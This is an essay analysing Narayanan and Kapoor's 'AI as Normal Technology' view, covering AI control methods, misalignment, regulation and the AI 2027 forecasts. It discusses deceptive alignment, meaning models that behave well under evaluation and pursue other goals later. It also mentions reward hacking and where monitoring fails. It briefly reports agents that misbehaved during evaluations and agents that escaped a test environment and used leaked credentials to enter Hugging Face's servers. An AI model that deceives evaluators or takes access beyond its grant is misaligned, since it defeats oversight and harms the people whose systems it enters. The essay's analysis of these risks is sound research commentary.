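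The diagram doesn't show that a system can gain power in two ways. People may give it power, for instance by letting an AI agent manage a company's accounts, or it may obtain access that nobody meant to give it, by exploiting a software flaw or deceiving an employee. Laws, professional rules and caution can limit how much power people give, and much of the essay's evidence is about these limits. They do far less to stop a system from taking access it wasn't given. In that case, the first arrow depends on whether the technical barriers hold, which proponents of the superintelligence view doubt.

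People might also lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, disruption alone can cause a loss of control, even if the systems responsible are far below superintelligence. If AI agents flooded a country's courts with so many claims that judges could no longer decide cases in time, the public would lose some control over its justice system, although no machine had taken charge of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow damage to institutions, but they treat it as a separate kind of risk, which this diagram does not cover.

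### Between trusting the model and approving every action

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the narrow control problem as how humans can stay in control of a system once it is superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to building a "galaxy brain" and keeping it in a box. They think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is leaving safety decisions to the model and relying on its alignment. The other is having a person approve every action, which removes much of the benefit of automation. That person either ends up approving actions without properly checking them or loses out to a competitor with fewer checks.

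Most of the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend lie in between, and many come from older fields such as cybersecurity and the engineering of safe systems. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices:

- *Least privilege* means that the agent has only the access its task requires. It can read invoices and prepare payments, but it cannot change a supplier's bank details.
- *Monitoring* means that software watches the payments as they happen and calls in a person when one looks unusual.
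- A *circuit breaker* stops all payments once the day's total passes a set limit.
- A *fail-safe* puts the system into a safe state when something breaks. If the monitoring software crashes, no money leaves the account.
- *Reversible actions* leave time to correct mistakes. The bank holds each payment for a day, during which an employee can cancel it.
- *Auditing* means that accountants test the agent before the company starts using it and check samples of its work from then on.

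AI safety researchers have added further methods. A second language model can check an action before the agent carries it out, developers can train agents to refer uncertain decisions to a person, and simpler, more reliable systems can oversee more capable ones.

Some of these methods would hold up better than others as AI improves. Monitoring and auditing work only if the overseer can recognise a bad action. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes a similar condition in the work of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people can contest power only if they can tell when its use is arbitrary. An accountant who cannot follow the agent's reasoning might miss a clever fraud, and so might a simpler AI system. A spending limit works even if nobody understands the agent, as long as the bank's software is secure enough to stop the agent getting round it. As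 agents become harder to understand, it would make sense to rely more on fixed limits. But fixed limits also restrict the useful things an agent can do, so competition would push companies to loosen them.

Control may also require some alignment. Chin and colleagues list four conditions for being in control: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the ability to react in time; and sufficient alignment between the goals of a system's parts and those of the whole. The methods above mostly provide the loop and some of the capacity. If an agent constantly worked against its employer, the employer would put more and more effort into catching it, and would at some point do better without it. Control is plausible without perfect alignment, but without any alignment it would probably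 take too much effort to be of much use.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, agrees in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would hold much beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor now write less confidently than they did in their guide. After loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They argued that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, but that methods will keep up with more capable agents only if people invest enough in them. They want research on better controls, work to turn known techniques into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They still expect additional money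 to achieve more in control than in alignment.

They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The original claim was mainly about what is technically possible, and it may well be right about that. But the concession matters because whether people stay in control also depends on whether companies pay for controls that slow them down.

### Overseeing AI as a job

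Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, both by overseeing it and by specifying precisely what it should do. Writing a clear specification takes a lot of effort, as anyone who has outsourced product development knows. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that work has changed this thoroughly before. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, while many factory workers today watch over automated lines, program robots, check quality and respond when equipment fails.

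"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the change already under way with Karen Levy's research on truck drivers. Besides driving, they keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, secure loads, inspect the truck twice a day, make repairs, guard valuable goods, deal with customers and paperwork, and may spend hours moving the truck around a yard while they wait for a loading bay. Levy expects automation to reach these tasks much later than highway driving.

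The example supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Narayanan and Kapoor draw. It shows that automating the main task of a job can leave people with a good deal of work, but little of that work is controlling AI. A driver who straps down a load or talks to a customer is doing work the machine can't do yet, and would do it whether or not software steered the truck.

According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland accepted in the 2025 debate that people would oversee AI at first, but expected this to last only briefly, until AI systems became better at monitoring one another. Some of the essay's own proposals would also automate much of the oversight, by having language models judge the actions of agents and simple systems supervise complex ones. People could still keep the final say over goals and limits, as a board of directors does, but that would take far fewer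 people than the essay's picture of future work suggests. The essay's prediction that people will stay in control could therefore come true even if its prediction about employment does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay involved mainly because of market forces, with support from regulation. They argue that AI systems nobody controls well will make too many errors to be profitable, even though it will always be tempting to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end. This reasoning is convincing when a company's errors hurt the company itself. The essay's history of industrial safety contains many cases, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which the harm fell on workers or customers instead. The argument is also weaker for a system that rarely fails. Such a system might be highly profitable for years, which would give its owner a strong reason to reduce oversight, even if a single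 failure could be disastrous.

### Speculative risk

In the essay, misalignment means that a system works as designed or commanded, and no user has ill intent, but the design or command did not capture what people wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they use "speculative" in a specific sense.

In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Unless someone intervened, the true chance was either 0 or 100%, because the asteroid was either on course for the Earth or not. The astronomers were uncertain because they didn't know its exact path, and further measurements resolved the question. Philosophers call this epistemic uncertainty. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty is mostly about events that have not happened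 yet, such as crises and decisions, and more observation is unlikely to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this stochastic uncertainty. A speculative risk, like that of the asteroid but unlike that of nuclear war, is one where the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is.

*AI as Normal Technology* compares the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the risk of an asteroid hitting Earth, where more measurements can reduce the uncertainty. It argues that the misalignment risk rests on assumptions about how AI systems work, which researchers can test. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the risk is more like that of nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of choices about how to use AI, on adversaries, and on behaviour that emerges only in use.

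Each description fits part of the problem. Researchers can investigate whether a training method produces systems that pursue unintended goals. A company releasing such a system anyway, under pressure from a rival, is much more like a political crisis. The research also differs from tracking an asteroid, which keeps to its path while astronomers measure it, so each measurement improves on the last. AI developers keep replacing the systems researchers are studying, so researchers may learn little about the next design from a reassuring result on the current one.

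Calling a risk speculative also doesn't determine how much effort it deserves. A 2% chance of a serious asteroid impact would justify buying more telescope time, and if the measurements were going to come too late, it could justify preparing a defence. Classifying misalignment as speculative is a good argument for research, but a weaker one for waiting unless there is some reason to expect research to settle the question before the dangerous systems exist.

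### Earning trust in minor roles

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations let an AI system make important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. They apply this to a well-known thought experiment about a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes the goal literally, seeks power to achieve it, and eventually turns all the world's resources into paperclips, including those that people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would give such a system the chance. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology rather than a matter of luck.

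This answers the thought experiment well. A system too literal-minded to understand what people want from an errand would fail very early. In general, a trial's chance of revealing a fault depends on how often the fault appears. If a system misbehaves in 1% of minor tasks, independently each time, a trial of 500 tasks will reveal the fault more than 99% of the time. The same trial will miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks about 99.5% of the time. If a system misbehaves only when it has real power, no trial in a minor role will reveal the fault, however long it lasts.

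That last possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment, is the main objection to the argument. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* recounts how Hubinger and other researchers described the way training could produce a model whose objective differs from the one its developers intended. Such a model might appear aligned during evaluation, because developers would correct it if it revealed its objective too early, and then pursue that objective after release. Trials in minor roles depend on a model's behaviour when little is at stake predicting its behaviour when much is at stake, which would not hold for a deceptive model.

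Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models. Proponents of the superintelligence view fear that a superintelligent system could hide its intentions from any test until it was ready to act. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, for developers to work on before release and throughout a system's use. They point out that tests for deception are already a standard part of safety evaluations and that better AI also helps people to detect it. Developers can also look inside a model, which cannot read their minds in return, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this advantage depends on the model's design and on investment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. A deceptive system that passed every test would still face the financial controls, safety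 rules and security measures that surround important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that some designs are more prone to misalignment than others. Agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long period are notorious for it. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, kept circling the same area to collect points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents built this way to be more often useless than dangerous in the real world, and they recommend research on alternatives.

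Calling deception an engineering problem is reasonable if engineers can learn from failures, as they did when they made aircraft safer largely by studying crashes. Deception is harder to learn from because it goes unnoticed when it succeeds. The approach therefore depends on early systems being bad at deception, so that developers can practise on them before better deceivers arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this, and in September 2026 they saw support for it in recent incidents, in which the misbehaviour of "rogue" agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding what they had done.

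The same incidents also weaken the argument about minor roles. Some of the agents misbehaved while their developers were evaluating them, and the two authors acknowledged that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. A trial protects people only if the system can do little damage during the trial. The agents' clumsiness is encouraging evidence, but the sample is biased, because nobody would have reported an agent that hid its misbehavior well.

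## What existing law can do, and how regulation should adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies may neglect basic precautions, which makes the law more important to their case. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that governments already have most of the legal tools they need. Most high-risk sectors have strict rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. A hospital is responsible for its patients' safety even when software reads the scans, as an airline is for its passengers' when software helps fly the plane. They think people who call AI regulation a "wild west" count only the rules written for AI models.

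"AI as Normal Technology" also says that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. That shows political interest, but we can't tell from the number of bills whether the law protects anyone. The paper's better evidence is the history of industrial safety.

### An old market failure

Companies in many industries have competed at the expense of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. In each case, companies could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety, and customers and workers could not easily judge the danger.

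Suppose a firm can save $1 million by skipping a safety test, and skipping it causes $5 million of expected harm to other people. If the firm pays for none of the harm, it has a reason to skip the test, and a rival that runs the test will have higher costs. To change this, a government can require the test and send inspectors, make the firm liable for the harm, or require labels or certificates so that customers can recognise careful firms and pay them more. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the race to cut safety ends once companies have to bear the costs of their own safety practices.

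It can last a long time. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after years of boiler explosions, and needed a much stronger one in 1852. Liability also works only if victims can show who harmed them. If they can prove the cause of a tenth of the harm, the firm in the example expects to pay $500,000 and still saves money by skipping the test. Liability deters it only when victims can trace more than a fifth of the harm. This condition explains much of the difference between the paper's two main cases, self-driving cars and social media.

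### Four makers of self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies' work on self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously, published safety data voluntarily and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse outcomes. Critics accused Tesla of using customers as test drivers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety.

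By April 2025 Waymo, the more careful company, was ahead of Uber and Cruise. Uber had sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on the robotaxi business. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause commercial success in this industry.

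Tesla is the hardest of the four to fit into this account. "AI as Normal Technology" left its case open because the company still faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. In June 2025 Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Two months later a Miami jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla's aggressive approach has cost it money but has not forced it out of the market. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from that of other advantages. Waymo, for example, began as a Google project in 2009, so it had an early start and a very rich parent.

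Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played a "small but helpful" role, through several light-touch regulators that set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a licence. Their account of Cruise suggests a larger role. They say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and a state agency, rather than customers, took its cars off the road. The example also shows that ordinary regulation can require permission in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building or distributing powerful models, but one of their best examples of successful regulation depends on a licence to use AI on public roads.

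By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were more worried about the opposite mistake, protecting existing arrangements at the expense of progress. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If the cars are safer, every year of unnecessary delay leads to more deaths. A regulator that was right to stop Cruise in 2023 could therefore do harm by treating every operator the same way now.

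### Why social media went differently

*AI as Normal Technology* describes a counterexample to its own argument, the algorithms that choose posts for social media users. These algorithms are a form of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations. Market forces did not align the companies' revenues with the public interest, and regulators were slow to act.

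Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons for the difference. First, after a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. If a teenager becomes depressed after years of using an app, the app is one of many possible causes, and researchers still disagree about the effects of social media in general. Second, societies have had more than a century to work out what they expect of transport companies. In the early decades of the car, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety at all.

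"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media. It therefore calls for governments to gather evidence early and for companies to disclose more. It also supports what the philosopher Seth Lazar calls anticipatory AI ethics, which means identifying the moral problems of a new technology early enough to influence how people use it.

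How much existing law can do depends on how many uses of AI resemble cars and how many resemble social media, which "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't estimate. An AI system that controls a surgical instrument is like a car, since the hospital has a regulator and an injured patient has a legal claim. A companion chatbot is closer to social media because its effects build up slowly and in private. Harm may be somewhat easier to attribute to a chatbot than to social media, since each conversation leaves a written record that a court can read. But no agency has long experience of supervising companion chatbots. Existing law is strongest where AI enters an activity that is already regulated, but people also use AI for activities that did not exist before.

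### Where rules can misfire

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to just apply old rules unchanged or write new ones quickly. Rules sort things into categories, and they can lock in products and business models that are still changing.

Some laws treat whole areas, such as insurance, hiring or welfare benefits, as high-risk, even though the risks of two tasks within one area can differ more than the risks of two areas do. In a benefits office, for example, one program might decide who receives money while another turns scanned forms into text. The European Union's AI Act partly deals with this problem by exempting some systems in its listed high-risk areas that perform only a narrow procedural task. But companies and officials will argue about what counts as narrow.

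A rule may also place a duty on the wrong party. One company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a product with it, and a third, such as a clinic, uses the product to draft treatment plans. The clinic and its software supplier can be responsible for checking those plans, but the company that trained the model can't, because it can't know that its model will be used this way.

This argument supports regulating uses of AI, but it does not show that governments should leave development alone. An article in Lawfare, published after the 2023 US executive order on AI, recommended regulating development, deployment and use together, as governments do in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new type of aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing. This early regulation is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument,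 because they cite aviation as a success. They can answer that a language model, unlike an aircraft, has thousands of purposes. Still, only the developer knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found and how well it protects the model from theft. They partly accept this, because they make an exception for rules that require developers to disclose information.

The third example is a law that recognises only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not fully automated. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims. Software approves the clear cases and sends 600 doubtful ones to staff, and auditors check a random sample of the software's approvals. If the law counts this as full automation because nobody approves each claim, the office has the same legal duties as one with no checks at all, so it has little legal reason to pay for them. It might even do better to hire someone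 to approve every claim without reading it, because the law might then not count the decisions as fully automated.

Flexible rules also have drawbacks. A list of high-risk areas is crude but easy to enforce, while judging each task separately requires skilled officials and gives companies more room to argue. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor write that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have weakened the American state's capacity to act. Yet the flexible regulation they propose is the most demanding kind, and they think the government struggles even with ordinary regulation.

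### Rules that speed adoption

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that more regulation does not necessarily slow adoption. For example, the US ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, so companies could sign contracts online without worrying that a court would later reject them. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the law with helping online commerce grow.

The second example is small drones. It was unclear how the law applied to them until 2016, when the FAA issued rules for the new industry. The numbers of registered drones, certified pilots and commercial uses then rose rapidly. "AI as Normal Technology" attributes this to legal clarity, but the rise also came partly from the removal of a barrier, since businesses had generally needed an individual FAA exemption to fly drones commercially. The rules also created the drone pilot's certificate, so the number of certificate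 holders started at zero and could only rise. The drone case shows that a good rule can open a market, but it is weaker evidence that businesses mainly wanted certainty.

AI has similar gaps. Courts often haven't settled who is liable when an AI product causes harm, and a cautious company may wait until they do. News publishers hesitate to let chatbots use their articles because AI companies have much more bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments could require the two sides to negotiate under a regulator's supervision. They also want public money for things that make AI more useful but that private firms tend to neglect, such as training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid.

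Governments also have to decide how quickly to adopt AI themselves. New York City released a chatbot, apparently without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law. But people who cannot understand tax or welfare rules already ask commercial chatbots for help, because governments are slow to offer anything better. AI as Normal Technology draws on the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who argues that agencies lose legitimacy when they perform badly, even if they follow every procedure. By that standard, a government can also fail the public by adopting AI too cautiously.

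### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction often propose stronger measures than these, and often justify them with expected-value calculations. A policymaker using this method multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. A 10% chance of an outcome worth U therefore counts the same as a certain outcome worth 0.1 × U.

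*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) rejects this method for AI, and the later essay summarises the reasons. An insurer can calculate probabilities from past car accidents and a poker player can calculate them from the known deck, but people forecasting extinction from AI have only their personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

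Suppose, as a made-up example, that a licensing law would cost $10 billion and halve the probability of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If the probability without the law is p, the law's expected benefit is 0.5 × p × $100 trillion, or $50 trillion × p, so the law is worth its cost if p is above 0.02%. A forecaster who puts p at 0.01% should oppose the law, because its expected benefit would be $5 billion. A forecaster who puts p at 10% should think it worth 500 times its cost. The calculation doesn't settle their disagreement about the law, because they still disagree about p.

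Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the other quantities in such a calculation. Nobody knows what society would lose by restricting AI, and they think some restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, so it is unclear whether restricting AI would raise or lower the risk. The result also depends on moral values, because a person who counts everyone who might ever live could treat extinction as an infinite loss. Any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice to prevent it.

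The remaining objection in "AI as Normal Technology" comes from the liberal principle that governments should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Funding defences against AI risks satisfies this principle more easily than requiring a licence to develop a model, even if a cost-benefit analysis rates the two policies equally. The paper cites the fight over California's 2024 AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars and advocates of technological progress. In the authors' experience, many of these scholars and advocates opposed the bill because the government's reasons made sense only to people who already shared its assumptions.

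*AI as Normal Technology* proposes two tests for policy instead of calculating expected value. Policymakers should prefer measures that people with very different values can accept and that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be false. The paper also calls on governments to reduce the uncertainty, for example by funding research into how criminals actually use AI. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports, so they miss incidents that journalists don't notice.

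### Refusing to estimate is also a bet

Deciding against a measure is also a choice. In the licensing example, a government that accepts the other figures but rejects the law is acting as though p were below 0.02%. If it doesn't state that number, its judgment is harder to see and criticise.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probability forecasts partly for this reason. They let other people check who is usually right about AI progress, and they can complement scenarios and predictions in words. Checking track records works well for forecasts of intermediate events, such as when AI will pass a certain test. It helps less with forecasts of extinction, because nobody can build a track record on an event that can happen at most once.

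*Radical Optionality* argues that governments facing uncertainty are tempted to delay, and that delay has its own risks. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) bases the same argument on the assumptions that there is a real possibility AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form that change would take, and that some government oversight of such a technology is inevitable. A government that accepts these assumptions should prepare to act in many different futures without committing to one.

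Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because they do not recommend waiting. Much of what they propose, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help in almost any future, so people can support it without estimating probabilities. They also advise policymakers to be ready to change course, which is close to the case for optionality.

The answer in "AI as Normal Technology" fails for measures that help in one future and do damage in another. The paper recommends promoting competition and open models, cautiously, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. This advice makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely enough, which is a judgment of probability even without a number. The liberal principle doesn't settle the matter either, because reasonable people can reject the belief that advanced AI is safe as well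 as the belief that it is dangerous, and they will bear the consequences if a company gets it wrong. The principle does support demanding public reasons from anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom.

### A name that invites misreading

The phrase "normal technology" may have made Narayanan and Kapoor's position sound more hostile to regulation than it is. In *The New "Normal"* (2026), an admiring review for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, the law professor Paul Ohm predicts that the phrase will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Very different people can invoke it, from scholars of racial bias to state legislators who want to keep their power to regulate AI. Ohm stresses that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Their argument does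 not extend to laws on the present harms of AI, including deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

Ohm's sympathetic review overstates the essay's position in one place. It reads "AI as Normal Technology" as saying that anything governments do now about the dangers of superintelligence would aim at the wrong target. In support, Ohm quotes the essay's remark that people will be better able to prepare for what comes next "if and when" a certain scenario arrives, and inserts superintelligence in brackets as the scenario. The original sentence refers to the world of advanced but controllable AI that the essay describes. The essay also recommends several measures as likely to help even if its view of AI's future is wrong.

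Ohm thinks the most useful thing about the name "normal technology" may be that it places the burden of proof on people who say AI is unlike every earlier technology. That is fair in a debate about history, but it does not mean regulators should presume a product is safe. Medicines are widely seen as a normal technology, yet drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it.

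The competing label has similar problems. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that grand metaphors for AI mislead the public and distort the law, and criticises President Trump's campaign to rename advanced AI "super intelligence". A legislature can learn very little from such names about which duties to impose on whom.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

Since AI as Normal Technology appeared, governments have written new rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on extraordinary intervention offers a way to judge these rules. It describes three features that make a measure more extraordinary, for any powerful technology. The measure may restrict an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists. It may limit the freedom of people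 who are not directly responsible for the harm. It may also bypass the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

| Measure | Main provisions | How it fits the authors' principles |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Well: it mainly requires information |
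| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Well, for the same reason |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Well: they support audits |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, since August 2026 | Evaluation of models, limits on market access, fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly: evaluation fits, but limits on access can be precautionary |
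| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments, including internal safety teams and outside auditors | Partly: the content fits, but no legislature passed it |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the news site The Paypers that also describes the California law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for almost all of these measures. Their 2025 essay recommends transparency requirements, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers, and the May 2026 essay names transparency and auditing as areas where they agree with people who don't see AI as a normal technology.

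These laws depart from "AI as Normal Technology" in one respect, because they regulate developers and the paper generally favors regulating uses. But a duty to disclose restricts a developer much less than a ban does, and it gives regulators evidence that they could not get from users.

The EU's powers, which The Next Web describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), go further. Withdrawing a model after a serious incident would resemble an ordinary product recall. Keeping a model off the market because of what somebody might do with it would have the first two features of an extraordinary intervention, but not the third, since Europe's lawmakers passed the AI Act in the usual way.

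Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed under the White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Narayanan and Kapoor had already placed voluntary testing before release low on their scale, and thought it could give defenders time to prepare. But a voluntary promise gives the public little protection if a company breaks it. A company may also find it hard to refuse a government that has other ways to punish it. Narayanan and Kapoor object much more strongly to the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which they call a worrying example of state control. By their criteria, the designation was more extraordinary than any of the state safety laws.

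The new laws are evidence against the broadest version of the claim that existing law is enough. Legislators in several places concluded that existing law did not reach frontier developers well enough, and events in 2026 supported that conclusion. Sinha recounts that AI agents in an evaluation got past the barriers around their test environment and used leaked credentials to enter the AI company Hugging Face's servers. Rules for hospitals or banks would not have applied because the agents were not working in either. Laws against hacking generally require intent, which is hard to assign when no person told the agents to break in. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption also covers such tests. California's law is better suited to this problem because it requires safety frameworks to cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use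 of its own models.

The narrower claim, that ordinary lawmaking can extend the law where it falls short, has held up better. Three American states and the EU extended their laws without using emergency powers. Whether the new rules work is still unknown. Two of the three state laws had not taken effect by early December 2026, and California's had been in force for less than a year.

### The pacing problem

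Legal scholars call regulation's difficulty in keeping up with technology the "pacing problem". Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be a problem even if AI spread no faster than it does now. The first yearly audits under Illinois law will start in 2028, more than five years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before general-purpose chatbots were common, and gained the power to enforce it against general-purpose models in August 2026.

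The federal record in the United States is weaker. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support. Kornbluh (2026) complains in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the government had renamed its AI testing centre twice while leaving it inside the Commerce Department. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the appeal of emergency measures partly to this kind of paralysis. One official can issue an order, whereas ordinary policy needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

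Existing law is already in force, so a medical regulator can reject an unsafe AI device without waiting for a new statute, provided it has staff who understand the device. New statutes take longer, and their definitions can go out of date while legislators negotiate. New York's revenue threshold exempts small companies from an expense they might struggle to afford, which helps competition. But the two authors say that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A small developer could therefore release a model as capable as one that New York regulated a few months earlier, without owing the state a safety framework.

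## The case that AI is not a normal technology

Ordinary lawmaking takes years, which does limited harm if AI changes society over decades. People who reject the normal technology view think AI may change society much faster. Their best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that follows AI almost month by month until it surpasses people at every task.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the best known of its five writers, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more engaging. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They said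 their goal was to predict accurately, not to make recommendations.

### The scenario and its dates

In the scenario, an invented American firm called OpenBrain is the leading AI company. In late 2025 it develops a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 the firm makes progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI's help. China's government starts to merge the country's AI research in mid-2026, and its spies steal OpenBrain's next model in February 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a model that writes software better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. During 2027 AI overtakes all humans at all tasks.

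The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. In the race ending, the worse of the two, the United States and China each rely on AI for defense against the other. Neither country's AI shares its makers' aims, and the two systems make a deal with each other.

The team was less certain about the year than the title suggests. At publication, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI of this kind, but their medians were later. They have since moved their forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply, was initially 2028, while Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By November 2025 the three medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement they signed with Narayanan and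 Kapoor. A month later, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

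The largest change came on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They were influenced most by an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

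The forecasts moved several years later and then back again within nineteen months, so the specific years they give do not deserve much confidence. The latest revision shows that the errors can go in either direction. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one the team now infers had under a 4% chance in even their most aggressive forecast.

The scenario's predictions about technology have been more accurate than its predictions about society. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged the scenario's section on coding in early 2026 very accurate, but saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects. The scenario's largest numerical error was in predicting how much public attention AI would receive. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed the same contrast in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast.

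### Cautious hospitals and impatient doctors

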